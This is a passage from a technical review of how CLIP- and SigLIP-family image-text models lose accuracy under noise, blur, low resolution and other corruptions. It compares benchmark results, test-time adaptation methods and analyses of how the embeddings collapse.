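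Adachi and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise the distortion. Given 15 prompts of the form "a photo corrupted by [corruption name]", it chose the right one 23.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Its accuracy was 79% for fog, 76% for motion blur and 69% for defocus blur, but less than 1% for reduced contrast, shot noise and impulse noise.

They conclude that CLIP cannot recognise types of distortion, but the test also depends on vocabulary. People who caption photographs may write "foggy" or "blurry", but few would write "shot noise". The test also gives a model no credit for classifying a picture as noisy if it labels shot noise as Gaussian noise. Poor recognition can't be the only reason the hint failed, because naming the distortion lowered accuracy even for fog, motion blur and defocus blur, the three types that the model recognised best.

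Other prompt experiments gave similar results. Maharana and colleagues tried several templates with four image encoders and found no large change in average accuracy at severity 5. Wang and colleagues searched automatically for prompt words that reduced classification errors. The new prompts raised the ViT-B/16 model's clean ImageNet accuracy from 66.9% to 69.5% but made little difference to its robustness.

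Tu and colleagues tested prompts written by language models, including some that describe what each class looks like. They used a mixture of ordinary and naturally shifted ImageNet images, but no blurred or noisy ones. The ViT-B/16 model scored 57% with one prompt, 59% with 80 prompts, and 58% to 60% with the sets written by language models. A ResNet-50 model scored 41%, 43%, and 42% to 44% with the same prompts.

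Changing the prompts left all five tested models close to the original line on the ImageNet-X factors. A better prompt raised accuracy on the unusual photographs about as much as its effect on overall accuracy would predict, so it did not add effective robustness. The more elaborate prompts also did not consistently improve calibration.

### What new text cannot restore

If heavy noise gave a photograph of a husky and a photograph of a wolf identical embeddings, both would get the same scores with any set of prompts. Rewriting the prompts might change the shared answer from "husky" to "wolf", but one photograph would still be misclassified.

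Adachi and colleagues express this through mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let X be the original image, X′ the distorted one and Z its embedding. The encoder computes Z from X′ alone, so Z cannot reveal more about X than X′ does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; X′)

The same reasoning applies to the last step. If the class texts are fixed in advance, the predicted class depends on the image only through Z, so it can't contain more information about X than Z does.

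The inequality sets a limit, but we can't tell from it how close the classifier comes to that limit. Real embeddings rarely coincide exactly, and the class texts may fail to use some of the differences that remain. In a relevant experiment, Adachi and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and trained a new final classifier on labelled distorted images. They tested it on ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten further types of distortion chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. With ten labelled images per class, the new classifier averaged 28.6%, below the 32.1% of the original text prompts. Ten examples per class are few for separating 1,000 classes, however, so a classifier trained on more images might have extracted more information from the same embeddings.

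Adjusting the text separately for each image helps a little. Test-time prompt tuning makes dozens of randomly cropped copies of a test image and adjusts the prompt's word vectors until the model's predictions for those copies become more confident. The limit doesn't apply here because the adjusted text contains information from the crops. On ImageNet-C-bar, the method raised the OpenCLIP model's average accuracy from 32.1% to 34.3%. On ImageNet-C, Maharana and colleagues found that it raised their model's average only from 24.5% to 24.9%, and accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 11.2% to 8.5%. The method is also slow, processing 1.8 images per second in Adachi and colleagues' timing test, compared with about 300 for the unmodified classifier.

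Changing the image encoder works better than changing the prompts. Adachi and colleagues added small adjustable matrices to the encoder and tuned them on the distorted test images, without using their labels. This raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 42.1% to 46.6% at severity 3 and from 23.1% to 27.1% at severity 5. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 67.0% to 67.8%. Maharana and colleagues adjusted a small part of both the image and text encoders, which raised their model's average accuracy at severity 5 from 24.5% to 30.7%.

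The original classifier must therefore have failed to use some of the information about the objects in the distorted images. But both methods learn from batches of images with the same kind of distortion, so they would be harder to apply to a single distorted image or to a collection in which each image is distorted differently.

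## CLIP and SigLIP tested on the same degraded images

Adachi and colleagues tested a SigLIP model and an OpenCLIP model on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The SigLIP model labelled 25.5% of the images correctly and the OpenCLIP model 23.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same distortions to tiny photographs, SigLIP scored 57.2% and OpenCLIP 68.6%. Other direct comparisons are just as mixed. Whether CLIP or SigLIP does better depends on the distortion, the test images, and whether the measure takes clean accuracy into account.

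### ImageNet-C, type by type

The table gives the accuracy of three models at severity 5, without any adaptation to the distorted images. OpenCLIP is the ViT-B/16 from the previous section. The third model is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into larger patches.

| Group | Distortion | SigLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 6.2% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
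| | Shot | 8.0% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| | Impulse | 8.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Blur | Defocus | 26.5% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| | Frosted glass | 12.3% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| | Motion | 16.6% | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| | Zoom | 20.4% | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| Weather | Snow | 31.9% | 27.8% | 23.8% |
| | Frost | 32.8% | 27.3% | 24.8% |
| | Fog | 42.5% | 34.4% | 28.4% |
| | Brightness | 62.2% | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| Digital | Contrast | 16.5% | 17.9% | 17.3% |
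| | Elastic stretching | 16.1% | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| | Pixelation | 45.3% | 36.9% | 30.2% |
| | JPEG compression | 36.6% | 36.8% | 29.4% |
| | **Average** | 25.5% | 23.1% | 22.1% |

SigLIP's lead over OpenCLIP comes almost entirely from snow, frost, fog, brightness and pixelation. On the other ten distortion types, including all the noise and blur types, the two models' averages differ by only 0.2 points.

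OpenAI's model has the lowest average accuracy of the three but the highest under noise, at about 13%, compared with about 7% for each of the other two. As in the previous section, two CLIP models trained with the same loss differ widely under noise.

SigLIP's small overall lead also disappears when each model's score is taken as a share of its accuracy on clean images. If the SigLIP model was the base version with 224-pixel inputs, which scores 76.2% on clean ImageNet, it retained about 33% of its accuracy, while OpenCLIP retained 34%. Larger SigLIP models and those with higher-resolution inputs have higher clean accuracy, so their retained share would be lower. SigLIP is therefore the slightly better choice for labelling these distorted images, but there is no sign that it loses a smaller share of its accuracy to distortion.

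Missing text padding may have spoiled some other tests of SigLIP, but it is probably not a problem here, because a model with badly processed class names would be unlikely to reach 62% accuracy on 1,000 classes under any distortion.

ImageNet-C results by distortion type do not seem to be available for SigLIP 2.

### The order changes on tiny photographs

These are the averages on CIFAR-10-C for each group of distortions:

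| Group | SigLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 34.1% | 54.1% | 39.4% |
| Blur | 59.2% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| Weather | 77.9% | 84.8% | 73.4% |
| Digital | 51.8% | 61.9% | 57.8% |
| **All 15 types** | 57.2% | 68.6% | 59.3% |

SigLIP comes last in every group except weather, most strikingly under noise. Under brightness changes, the mildest distortion, it scores 86.6% against 81.9% for OpenAI's model, so it can recognise the ten classes well enough. Under Gaussian noise, it scores 28% against 35% for the same model.

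Pixelation is the only type of distortion on which SigLIP leads on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C it scores 57.2%, and the two CLIP models score about 51%. This advantage doesn't extend to every kind of blocky image, since SigLIP scores 44.0% on JPEG compression, the lowest of the three models.

Methods that adapt a model to its test images change the ranking again. Adachi and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10-C, including the three from the previous section. Maharana and colleagues developed BATCLIP.

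| Method | SigLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.2% | 68.6% | 59.3% |
| Test-time prompt tuning | 33.5% | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Tuning matrices in the image encoder | 62.1% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| BATCLIP | 71.8% | 79.0% | 67.9% |

With BATCLIP, SigLIP gains almost 15 points and overtakes OpenAI's model, so much of its deficit was recoverable.

Test-time prompt tuning helps both CLIP models but cuts SigLIP's accuracy by 24 points. SigLIP's accuracy falls from 86.6% to 26.1% on brightened images, which are almost undamaged, but rises from 55.4% to 65.4% on low-contrast images, which are badly faded. This pattern seems more likely to come from a mismatch between the method's image processing and the pixel values SigLIP requires than from a weakness in SigLIP.

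Koddenbrock and colleagues tested both families on images of manufactured objects, and which family did better also depended on the measure. Their distortions include rotation, mirror flips and added shadows as well as blur and noise, so neither of their measures isolates the effect of poor image quality.

### Fog and blur that depend on distance

The 3D Common Corruptions benchmark uses the geometry of a scene to imitate real effects, such as fog hiding a distant hill more than a nearby car, or a camera focused on a face blurring the background. Tu and colleagues used ImageNet's validation photographs with six of the benchmark's distortions: fog, near focus, far focus, camera flash, and two kinds of motion blur, from movement across the scene and movement into it.

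| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 59% | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| Accuracy on 3D distortions | 34% | 38% | 46% | 46% |

SigLIP's lead at base size shrinks from nine points to four. At large size, a lead of three points vanishes.

The general figure in the first row is an average over seven test sets, made up of ImageNet's validation images and six natural distribution shifts. It is not a clean baseline for the distorted photographs, so dividing the second row by the first does not give retained accuracy.

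Published accuracies on clean ImageNet are a better baseline because the distorted photographs come from the same collection. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 68.3% on clean images and SigLIP's scores 76.2%, so each kept about 50% of its clean accuracy under distortion. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 75.5% and SigLIP's ViT-L/16 with 256-pixel inputs scores 80.5%, so CLIP kept about 61% and SigLIP about 57%. These retained shares are approximate because the clean scores come from other tests, perhaps with different prompts, and the distorted scores are rounded to whole points.

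At base size, SigLIP has higher accuracy than CLIP on distorted images and matches it on retained accuracy. At large size, SigLIP matches CLIP on distorted images and has slightly lower retained accuracy.

A four-point lead is also small compared with the differences among CLIP models. Tu and colleagues tested several ViT-B/16 models trained with the softmax loss on different web datasets, and the models' accuracy on the 3D distortions ranged from 19% to 40%. The best was trained on DFN-2B, which is heavily filtered, and scored two points above SigLIP. The ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B reached 50%, four points above the large SigLIP model.

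### Calibration: worse before adjustment, better after it

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

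Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. A model that is 80% confident on every image but right on only 74% of them has an error of 0.06.

Tu and colleagues measured this error before and after temperature scaling, their adjustment of each model's temperature on clean ImageNet images.

| Model | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
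| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The paper's summary table describes SigLIP as "weak on calibration", but its discussion of the results refers to SigLIP's "low calibration error". Each description fits part of the data, because SigLIP has the larger error before scaling and the smaller error afterwards, at both sizes.

The gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, and rounding to two decimals could account for much of them. ViTamin, another image-text model in the same comparison, had calibration errors of 0.37 at base size and 0.21 at large size before scaling. By comparison, CLIP and SigLIP are almost equally well calibrated.

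None of the test images had artificial blur or noise added, so the figures can't show which model's confidence is more reliable on distorted photographs. The figures probably also depend on computing SigLIP's confidence with a softmax, as is usual for temperature scaling, rather than a sigmoid.

### Images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels

In the largest comparison, Pathak and colleagues tested 66 models from ten families, including nine OpenAI CLIP models and eight SigLIP models, on low-resolution images. They shrank the images to 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels on a side. The images came from 15 datasets, which cover everyday objects, textures, satellite pictures and fine distinctions such as aircraft types.

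Accuracy starts to fall noticeably at 64 pixels and drops steeply below 32. EVA-CLIP, a family of CLIP-type models with an improved training recipe, is typical. Its ViT-B/16 averaged 69.6% over the 15 datasets at full resolution, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Many of the mistakes are understandable, such as labeling a vulture as a bald eagle.

Pathak and colleagues found that model families with more training data tended to be somewhat more robust, but they name SigLIP as an exception. They list it with 10 billion training pairs, yet it was less robust than the top families, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP, CLIPA and OpenCLIP, which learned from at most 5 billion. The 10 billion figure probably describes the whole of Google's WebLI collection, though, and SigLIP's main models trained on the English part, so the exception may be smaller than it looks.

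SigLIP fell short of that prediction, but it may still be at least as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on only 400 million pairs. Comparing the two properly would require scores for models of the same size. The paper's appendix lists such scores for CLIP, but SigLIP's results appear only in charts.

#### How the weighted score works

The simplest summary of a model's robustness is its retained accuracy, averaged over the 15 datasets. Pathak and colleagues found that this average hides how models perform on some of the datasets. They ranked all 66 models by the average and compared that ranking with the ranking on each dataset, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At 16 pixels, the correlation was 0.99 for ImageNet but only 0.26 for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Most of the datasets produce rankings similar to ImageNet's, so the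 average ranking follows theirs rather than EuroSAT's.

Their alternative gives each dataset d a weight w_d:

weighted score = Σ_d (w_d · Γ_d) / Σ_d w_d

Γ_d is the model's retained accuracy on that dataset, with the earlier correction for models close to guessing. An optimisation program searched for weights that would make the overall ranking agree as closely as possible with the rankings on EuroSAT, ImageNet-A (a set of difficult natural photographs), ImageNetV2 and a collection of textures.

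The correlation with EuroSAT rose to 0.49 and the correlation with ImageNet fell to 0.93, but the resulting score depends heavily on a few datasets. EuroSAT, ImageNet-A and the aircraft dataset together account for 62% of the weight, and ImageNet accounts for 3%. Four others, including the food photographs, account for about 0.2% each.

The choice between the two averages affects the ranking even within the CLIP family:

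| CLIP model | 32 pixels, simple average | 32 pixels, weighted | 16 pixels, simple average | 16 pixels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 52.4% | 44.5% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.0% | 44.9% | 21.0% | 19.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 63.4% | 51.4% | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 61.1% | 50.7% | 24.4% | 17.8% |

At 16 pixels, ViT-L/14 is clearly more robust than ViT-B/16 by the simple average but less robust by the weighted average. ResNet-50 retains about half as much accuracy as ViT-B/32 by the simple average but scores slightly higher by the weighted one. At 32 pixels, both averages give the same order. Any ranking of CLIP against SigLIP at 16 pixels would therefore need both averages to be informative.

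#### Model size and input resolution

Models with more parameters were more robust on average across the 66 versions. The table shows the same trend for CLIP at 32 pixels, where ViT-L/14 retains 63% and ViT-B/16 retains 53%. Computation per image was a poor predictor of robustness, with many exceptions.

A higher input resolution tends to make results worse. ViT-L/14@336px, the CLIP version with the best results on clean images, scores slightly below the standard ViT-L/14 in all four columns. Pathak and colleagues suggest this is because a 16-pixel image has to be enlarged more to fill a 336-pixel input. SigLIP has several high-resolution versions, which may lower the family's average.

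#### The early layers change most

Pathak and colleagues compared the layers of an EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 at low resolution with the same layers at 224 pixels to find where the damage occurs. The first layers differed more than the deeper ones, but the final embeddings of different foods still overlapped at 16 pixels.

They then tried to repair the damage. They left the model's weights unchanged and added a learned correction to every patch's vector at each layer. They trained these corrections on synthetic images generated from 7,000 captions, so that the corrected model's embedding of a shrunken image would be close to the original model's embedding of the full-size image.

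Corrections at every layer raised the simple average at 16 pixels from 38.0% to 42.4%. Starting them only after the eighth of the 12 layers raised it to 39.6%, and starting after the eleventh raised it to 38.4%. The corrections worked best when they started early, which supports the finding that low resolution affects the early layers most. They lowered the model's accuracy at full resolution by less than a point. MetaCLIP benefited more, with average accuracy at 16 pixels rising from 23.4% to 30.2%.

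Sharpening the images first did not help. Pathak and colleagues ran shrunken images through five super-resolution programs, which try to reconstruct missing detail, before passing them to EVA-CLIP. At 16 pixels, the model averaged 25.0% without the programs and between 8.8% and 20.9% with them, so the reconstructed detail made the results worse.

### SigLIP 2 on hard photographs and misleading text

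SigLIP 2 does well on pictures that are difficult for reasons other than image quality. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared it with CLIP on four sets of such images:

- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, with less than 15% confidence in the right class. People recognise about 90% of them.
- RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects carrying a misleading label, such as a sticker with the name of something else.
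- A typographic version of ImageNet has wrong class names printed over the pictures.
- The last set contains generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search procedure kept rewriting the prompts to produce more pictures that a classifier would get wrong.

SigLIP 2 was the most accurate family on nearly all of them. CLIP did worst on the generated animals, with an accuracy of 38%. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each answer suggest that CLIP misclassified labelled objects partly because its attention moved from the object to the written word. SigLIP 2 showed a weaker form of the same shift, mainly when the object itself was unclear.

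These changes add false clues, such as a sticker that reads "dog" on a photograph of a cat, but leave every detail of the cat intact, unlike noise, blur or compression. A model that ignores every such clue could still fail on a grainy picture. Jia and colleagues also compare model families without matching the models for size, and SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in more than its loss.

One kind of robustness can carry over poorly to another. In their tests, robust CLIP models, which were trained further to resist adversarial perturbations, scored only 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP on both.

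Tu and colleagues found a similar advantage for the original SigLIP on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images of objects with unusual backgrounds, materials or textures. Each model chose between the right label and three wrong ones. When the wrong labels were those that most confused a ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-L/14@336px scored 92% on unusual materials and 95% on unusual textures, while SigLIP's So400m model scored 96% and 99%.

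On the same pictures, the gap grew from four points to about fifty when the wrong options for each model were the labels it was most likely to choose by mistake. CLIP then scored 13% to 14% and SigLIP 61% to 65%. The SigLIP model is also somewhat larger than the CLIP model, and the pictures again show unusual content rather than image damage.

### Blur in two compressed chat models

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* compares two chat models that fit on a single graphics card. SmolVLM2-500M uses a SigLIP image encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses its own image encoder and has far more parameters, here reduced to four bits each. Neither model uses CLIP, so the study provides only indirect evidence about how CLIP and SigLIP compare.

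The test used 100 images that both models had classified correctly. After moderate Gaussian blur, roughly severity 2 on the ImageNet-C scale, each model still classified 97 correctly. The difference was not significant (p = 0.68), and the 95% confidence interval for each model's drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 7 percentage points.

Two more versions of Qwen answered questions about the same blurred images. The seven-billion-parameter model at higher precision stayed at 97%, while a three-billion-parameter model fell from 81% to 77%. SmolVLM2 lost three points, one fewer than the smaller Qwen. This does not support the study's suggestion that SigLIP's fixed input size might make SmolVLM2 more sensitive to blur than Qwen, which can process an image at several scales.

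With so few errors, however, the test could have missed a sizeable difference. If one model had made no mistakes on the blurred images, the other would have needed at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in the study's statistical test. The set was also probably easier than average because it included only pictures that both models had already got right, which made blur even less likely to reveal a difference between them.

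## What distortion does to the image embedding

Distortion such as noise or blur makes the embeddings of different images more alike, and classes such as dogs, trucks and ships become harder to tell apart. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, call this pattern variance collapse. They found it in three CLIP models with all 15 types of distortion in the standard benchmarks, and its extent correlates closely with the loss of accuracy. It is less clear that the collapse causes the errors, because a zero-shot classifier compares images with class texts and not with one another.

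### Measuring the collapse

Let xᵢ be the embedding of image i, x̄_c the average embedding of the images in class c, and x̄ the average embedding of all images. With C classes, and vertical bars for the length of a vector:

inter-class variance = (1/C) Σ_c |x̄_c − x̄|²

intra-class variance = (1/C) Σ_c (average of |xᵢ − x̄_c|² over the images in class c)

Between-class variance measures how far apart the classes lie, and within-class variance measures how widely the images within a class are spread. Their sum is the total variance. Because every embedding has length 1, the total variance equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen images, provided the classes are equally large. A fall in total variance therefore means that the image embeddings are becoming more similar on average.

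Bao and colleagues measured these variances on CIFAR-100-C for 15 distortions at five severities each and for the clean images, making 76 settings in total. Both variances fell steadily as severity rose. The table shows how strongly each correlates with accuracy on this benchmark and two others.

| Model and benchmark | Inter-class | Intra-class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
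| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The middle column shows that accuracy falls as the spread within each class shrinks, even though a smaller spread should make classification easier if nothing else changed. Stronger distortion probably lowers both, and it could also account for part of the 0.98 correlation between accuracy and inter-class variance.

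### A model of how the variances shrink

To explain the collapse, Bao and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model with two equally common classes. Before the encoder scales an embedding to length 1, it has four parts:

- The class signal points one way for the first class and the opposite way for the second. Its squared length is A.
- Irrelevant features, such as the background, take the value +1 or −1 at random in each of B dimensions.
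- The shared shift is the same for every image and grows with severity s. Its squared length is s²D.
- Random noise takes the value +s or −s in each of N dimensions, independently for every image.

The squared length of the whole vector is A + B + s²(D + N). Scaling the vector to length 1 divides every squared part by that total. With a very large number of images, the variances approach:

inter-class variance = A / (A + B + s²(D + N))

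intra-class variance = (B + s²N) / (A + B + s²(D + N))

Only the denominator of the first formula contains s, so inter-class variance always falls as distortion gets stronger. The class signal stays the same size, but it makes up a smaller share of the embedding.

For example, let A = 4, B = 4, D = 6 and N = 2. Here s is a number in the model, not one of the benchmark's five levels.

| Severity s | Squared length before scaling | Inter-class variance | Intra-class variance | Average similarity, same class | Average similarity, different classes |
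|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

As distortion increases, the embeddings of images from the same class become more similar, but the similarity between images from different classes rises much faster. The gap between the two kinds of pairs shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2.

In the model, intra-class variance falls only if D is greater than A × N/B, which is 2 in this example. Without a shared shift (D = 0), it would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.75, because random noise scatters images of the same class. Bao and colleagues saw it fall in real embeddings and concluded that common distortions add a large shared shift. In their view, the encoder adds information about the distortion itself to the embedding, which dilutes the information about the class.

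A loss of detail could also make both variances fall, even without a growing shift. In the model, distortion only adds to the embedding, but blur and low resolution also remove detail. Suppose that clean embeddings share a component with a squared length of 8, and that A and B are both 4. Both variances are then 4/16, or 0.25. If distortion halves A and B and adds nothing, both fall to 2/12, or about 0.17. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and Bao and colleagues did not test it.

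### Why crowding alone does not change the answer

In this model, a large collapse can also leave accuracy unchanged. Scaling an embedding to length 1 divides its similarity to every class text by the same positive number, so the margins shrink but the highest-scoring class stays the same.

Suppose the two class texts in the example differ only along the class signal. Before scaling, the right class leads by an amount proportional to A, which is 4 at every severity. Dividing by the vector's length gives margins of 1.41, 1.00 and 0.63. The classifier still labels every image correctly, even though inter-class variance has fallen by 80%.

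As in the flip condition above, an error occurs only if the image embedding moves toward the text embedding of a wrong class. Suppose the difference between the text embeddings also lies partly along the shared shift, so that the shift raises the second class's score relative to the first's by 3s before scaling.

| Severity s | Lead of the right class, first-class images | Lead of the right class, second-class images |
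|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | −2 | 10 |

At s = 2, the classifier gets every image of the first class wrong and every image of the second class right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the variances are the same as before. Random noise can also cause errors if the text embeddings differ along the dimensions it affects, but it pushes some images toward the right class and others away from it.

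These results come from the formulas rather than an experiment. They suggest that inter-class variance is closely related to accuracy because it measures how large the disturbance is relative to the class signal. A larger disturbance is more likely to have a component toward the text embedding of a wrong class, but whether it does depends on its direction, which the variances don't measure.

### Similarity, confidence and distance from the texts

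Adachi and colleagues found the same crowding in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, using different measures. Their uniformity loss is the average of exp(−|x₁ − x₂|²) over pairs of image embeddings. It equals 1 if all embeddings coincide and falls as they spread out.

They also measured the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is 0 when the prediction is completely certain and 6.9 when all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally likely. Their third measure was the earth mover's distance between the image embeddings and the class text embeddings. This is the smallest average angle, in radians, through which one set would have to move to match the other.

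| Test images | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Entropy | Distance from texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 67.0% | 0.513 | 0.75 | 1.291 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 74.4% | 0.500 | 0.60 | 1.348 |
| Brightness | 54.8% | 0.601 | 1.06 | 1.293 |
| JPEG compression | 36.8% | 0.630 | 1.63 | 1.293 |
| Defocus blur | 28.2% | 0.682 | 2.01 | 1.298 |
| Contrast | 17.9% | 0.744 | 3.25 | 1.337 |
| Elastic stretching | 13.4% | 0.706 | 2.30 | 1.341 |
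| Gaussian noise | 6.0% | 0.855 | 3.77 | 1.299 |
| All 15 distortions | 23.1% | 0.715 | 2.40 | 1.311 |

All the distorted images are at severity 5. If every pair of images were equally similar, a uniformity loss of 0.513 would correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.67, and 0.855 to 0.92. Even clean ImageNet photographs therefore seem to have fairly similar embeddings in this model, whereas clean images in Bao and colleagues' model have an average similarity of zero.

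These figures partly address the earlier concern about severity, because they compare distortions at the same nominal level. Across the 15 types, the correlation between uniformity loss and accuracy is −0.90. However, severity 5 is more damaging for some types than others, so the strength of the distortion could still be driving both. The relation is also inexact, since elastic stretching causes less crowding than reduced contrast but leads to lower accuracy.

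Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the classes. Entropies of 0.75, 2.40 and 3.77 correspond to even splits among about 2, 11 and 44 classes. With a high scale, CLIP usually gives one class a much higher probability than the others on clean photographs, but on very noisy ones many class texts score almost equally well.

Distortion hardly changes the angle between the image and text embeddings, which rises from about 74 degrees for clean images to 75 degrees for the average distortion. Under Gaussian noise, where accuracy falls to 6%, the angle is 74.4 degrees. The renditions in ImageNet-R lie further from the texts, at 77 degrees, yet the model classifies them more accurately than ordinary photographs. A widening gap between images and texts is therefore a poor explanation for the errors on distorted images.

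Adachi and colleagues made these measurements only on OpenCLIP, and Bao and colleagues studied only CLIP models. SigLIP's embeddings may collapse in the same way, but neither group tested them.

#### The argument from lost information

Where Bao and colleagues emphasise what distortion adds to the embedding, Adachi and colleagues emphasise what it takes away. They start from the limit described in the section on prompts: an embedding Z of a distorted image X′ cannot reveal more about the original image X than X′ does. Written with entropies, the limit becomes:

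H(Z) ≤ H(X) − H(X|X′) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) measures the variety of the embeddings. H(X) is the variety of the original photographs, which distortion doesn't affect. H(X|X′) is the uncertainty that remains about the original once the distorted version is known, and it grows as the distortion gets stronger. H(Z|X) measures how much the embedding of a single original can vary, and Adachi and colleagues assume that it changes little. Under that assumption, the upper limit on H(Z) falls as the distortion gets stronger, so they expect the embeddings to become less varied.

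The assumption is reasonable for a fixed blur, since the same photograph always produces the same blurred copy and the same embedding. It is harder to defend for random noise, where Adachi and colleagues measured the greatest crowding. Two noisy copies of one photograph contain different speckles and can have different embeddings, so H(Z|X) should increase with the noise.

A lower limit also doesn't force the embeddings closer together. If every embedding moved halfway toward a common point, they would become more similar but stay distinct, so no information would be lost. An encoder could also lose information by merging similar photographs into a few clusters that lie far apart. Lost information could plausibly contribute to the crowding, especially for blur and low resolution, but the inequality doesn't establish it as the cause.

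### Embeddings record how a picture was made

Bao and colleagues' explanation requires the encoder to record the distortion itself, and there is good evidence that image-text models record even slight changes to an image. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They altered photographs in ways that people often can't see and tested whether they could identify the alteration from the embeddings.

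Their tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained on an encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder. If the probe identifies the alteration more often than guessing would, the embeddings must contain information about it. They ran four such tests:

| Alteration | Options | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | three quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour | 17% |
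| Sharpening | none, moderate or strong | 33% |
| Resizing | original, half or double size | 33% |
| Interpolation (the method used to resize) | four methods | 25% |

On ImageNet photographs, probes on image-text models could exceed 80% accuracy for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but probes on the best models did much better than guessing. Probes generally did worst on encoders trained on images alone. Among the image-text models, they were less accurate for JPEG compression on SigLIP than on some others.

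This result is compatible with the earlier finding that OpenCLIP named the right distortion only 23.5% of the time, because that test relied on text prompts, while a probe learns directly from labelled embeddings. An image embedding can contain information about JPEG compression even if the text embedding of "JPEG compression" doesn't point in the matching direction. The tests also used different distortions, so their scores aren't comparable.

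#### Traces of the camera

The embeddings also contain information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their technical data. They covered the central 95% of each image to keep the probes from relying on what the pictures showed. Probes on every image-text model identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and on some models more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

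In a second test, they left the photographs uncovered, found the ten images most similar to each one, and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or non-smartphone.

| Encoder | Training | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | images and texts | 70.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images and texts | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | images alone | 58.3% |
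| ConvNeXt-B | labelled images | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | labelled images | 53.1% |

An image's neighbours share its camera type more often in CLIP's embedding space than in SigLIP's, but the training loss may not contribute to this difference. This CLIP encoder has 304 million parameters and takes 336-pixel inputs, while the SigLIP encoder has 93 million parameters, takes 256-pixel inputs and was trained on different data. Some of the matches may also come from the subject, since people photograph different things with phones than with other cameras.

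Ramos and colleagues removed that last problem by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture as the query, an encoder had to find the other picture of the pair in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. A model that was almost perfect in the easier version could fall below 85%, even though the correct picture was nearly identical to the query.

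#### When the traces cause errors

A processing trace in the embedding can lower or raise accuracy, depending on which labelled images share it. Ramos and colleagues classified images by the labels of their nearest neighbours and varied which labelled images had the same processing setting, such as JPEG quality, as the test image. Accuracy fell sharply for the most sensitive models when only images of the wrong classes shared the test image's setting, and it rose when only images of the right class did. It usually fell only slightly when all the labelled images had one setting and the test image had another.

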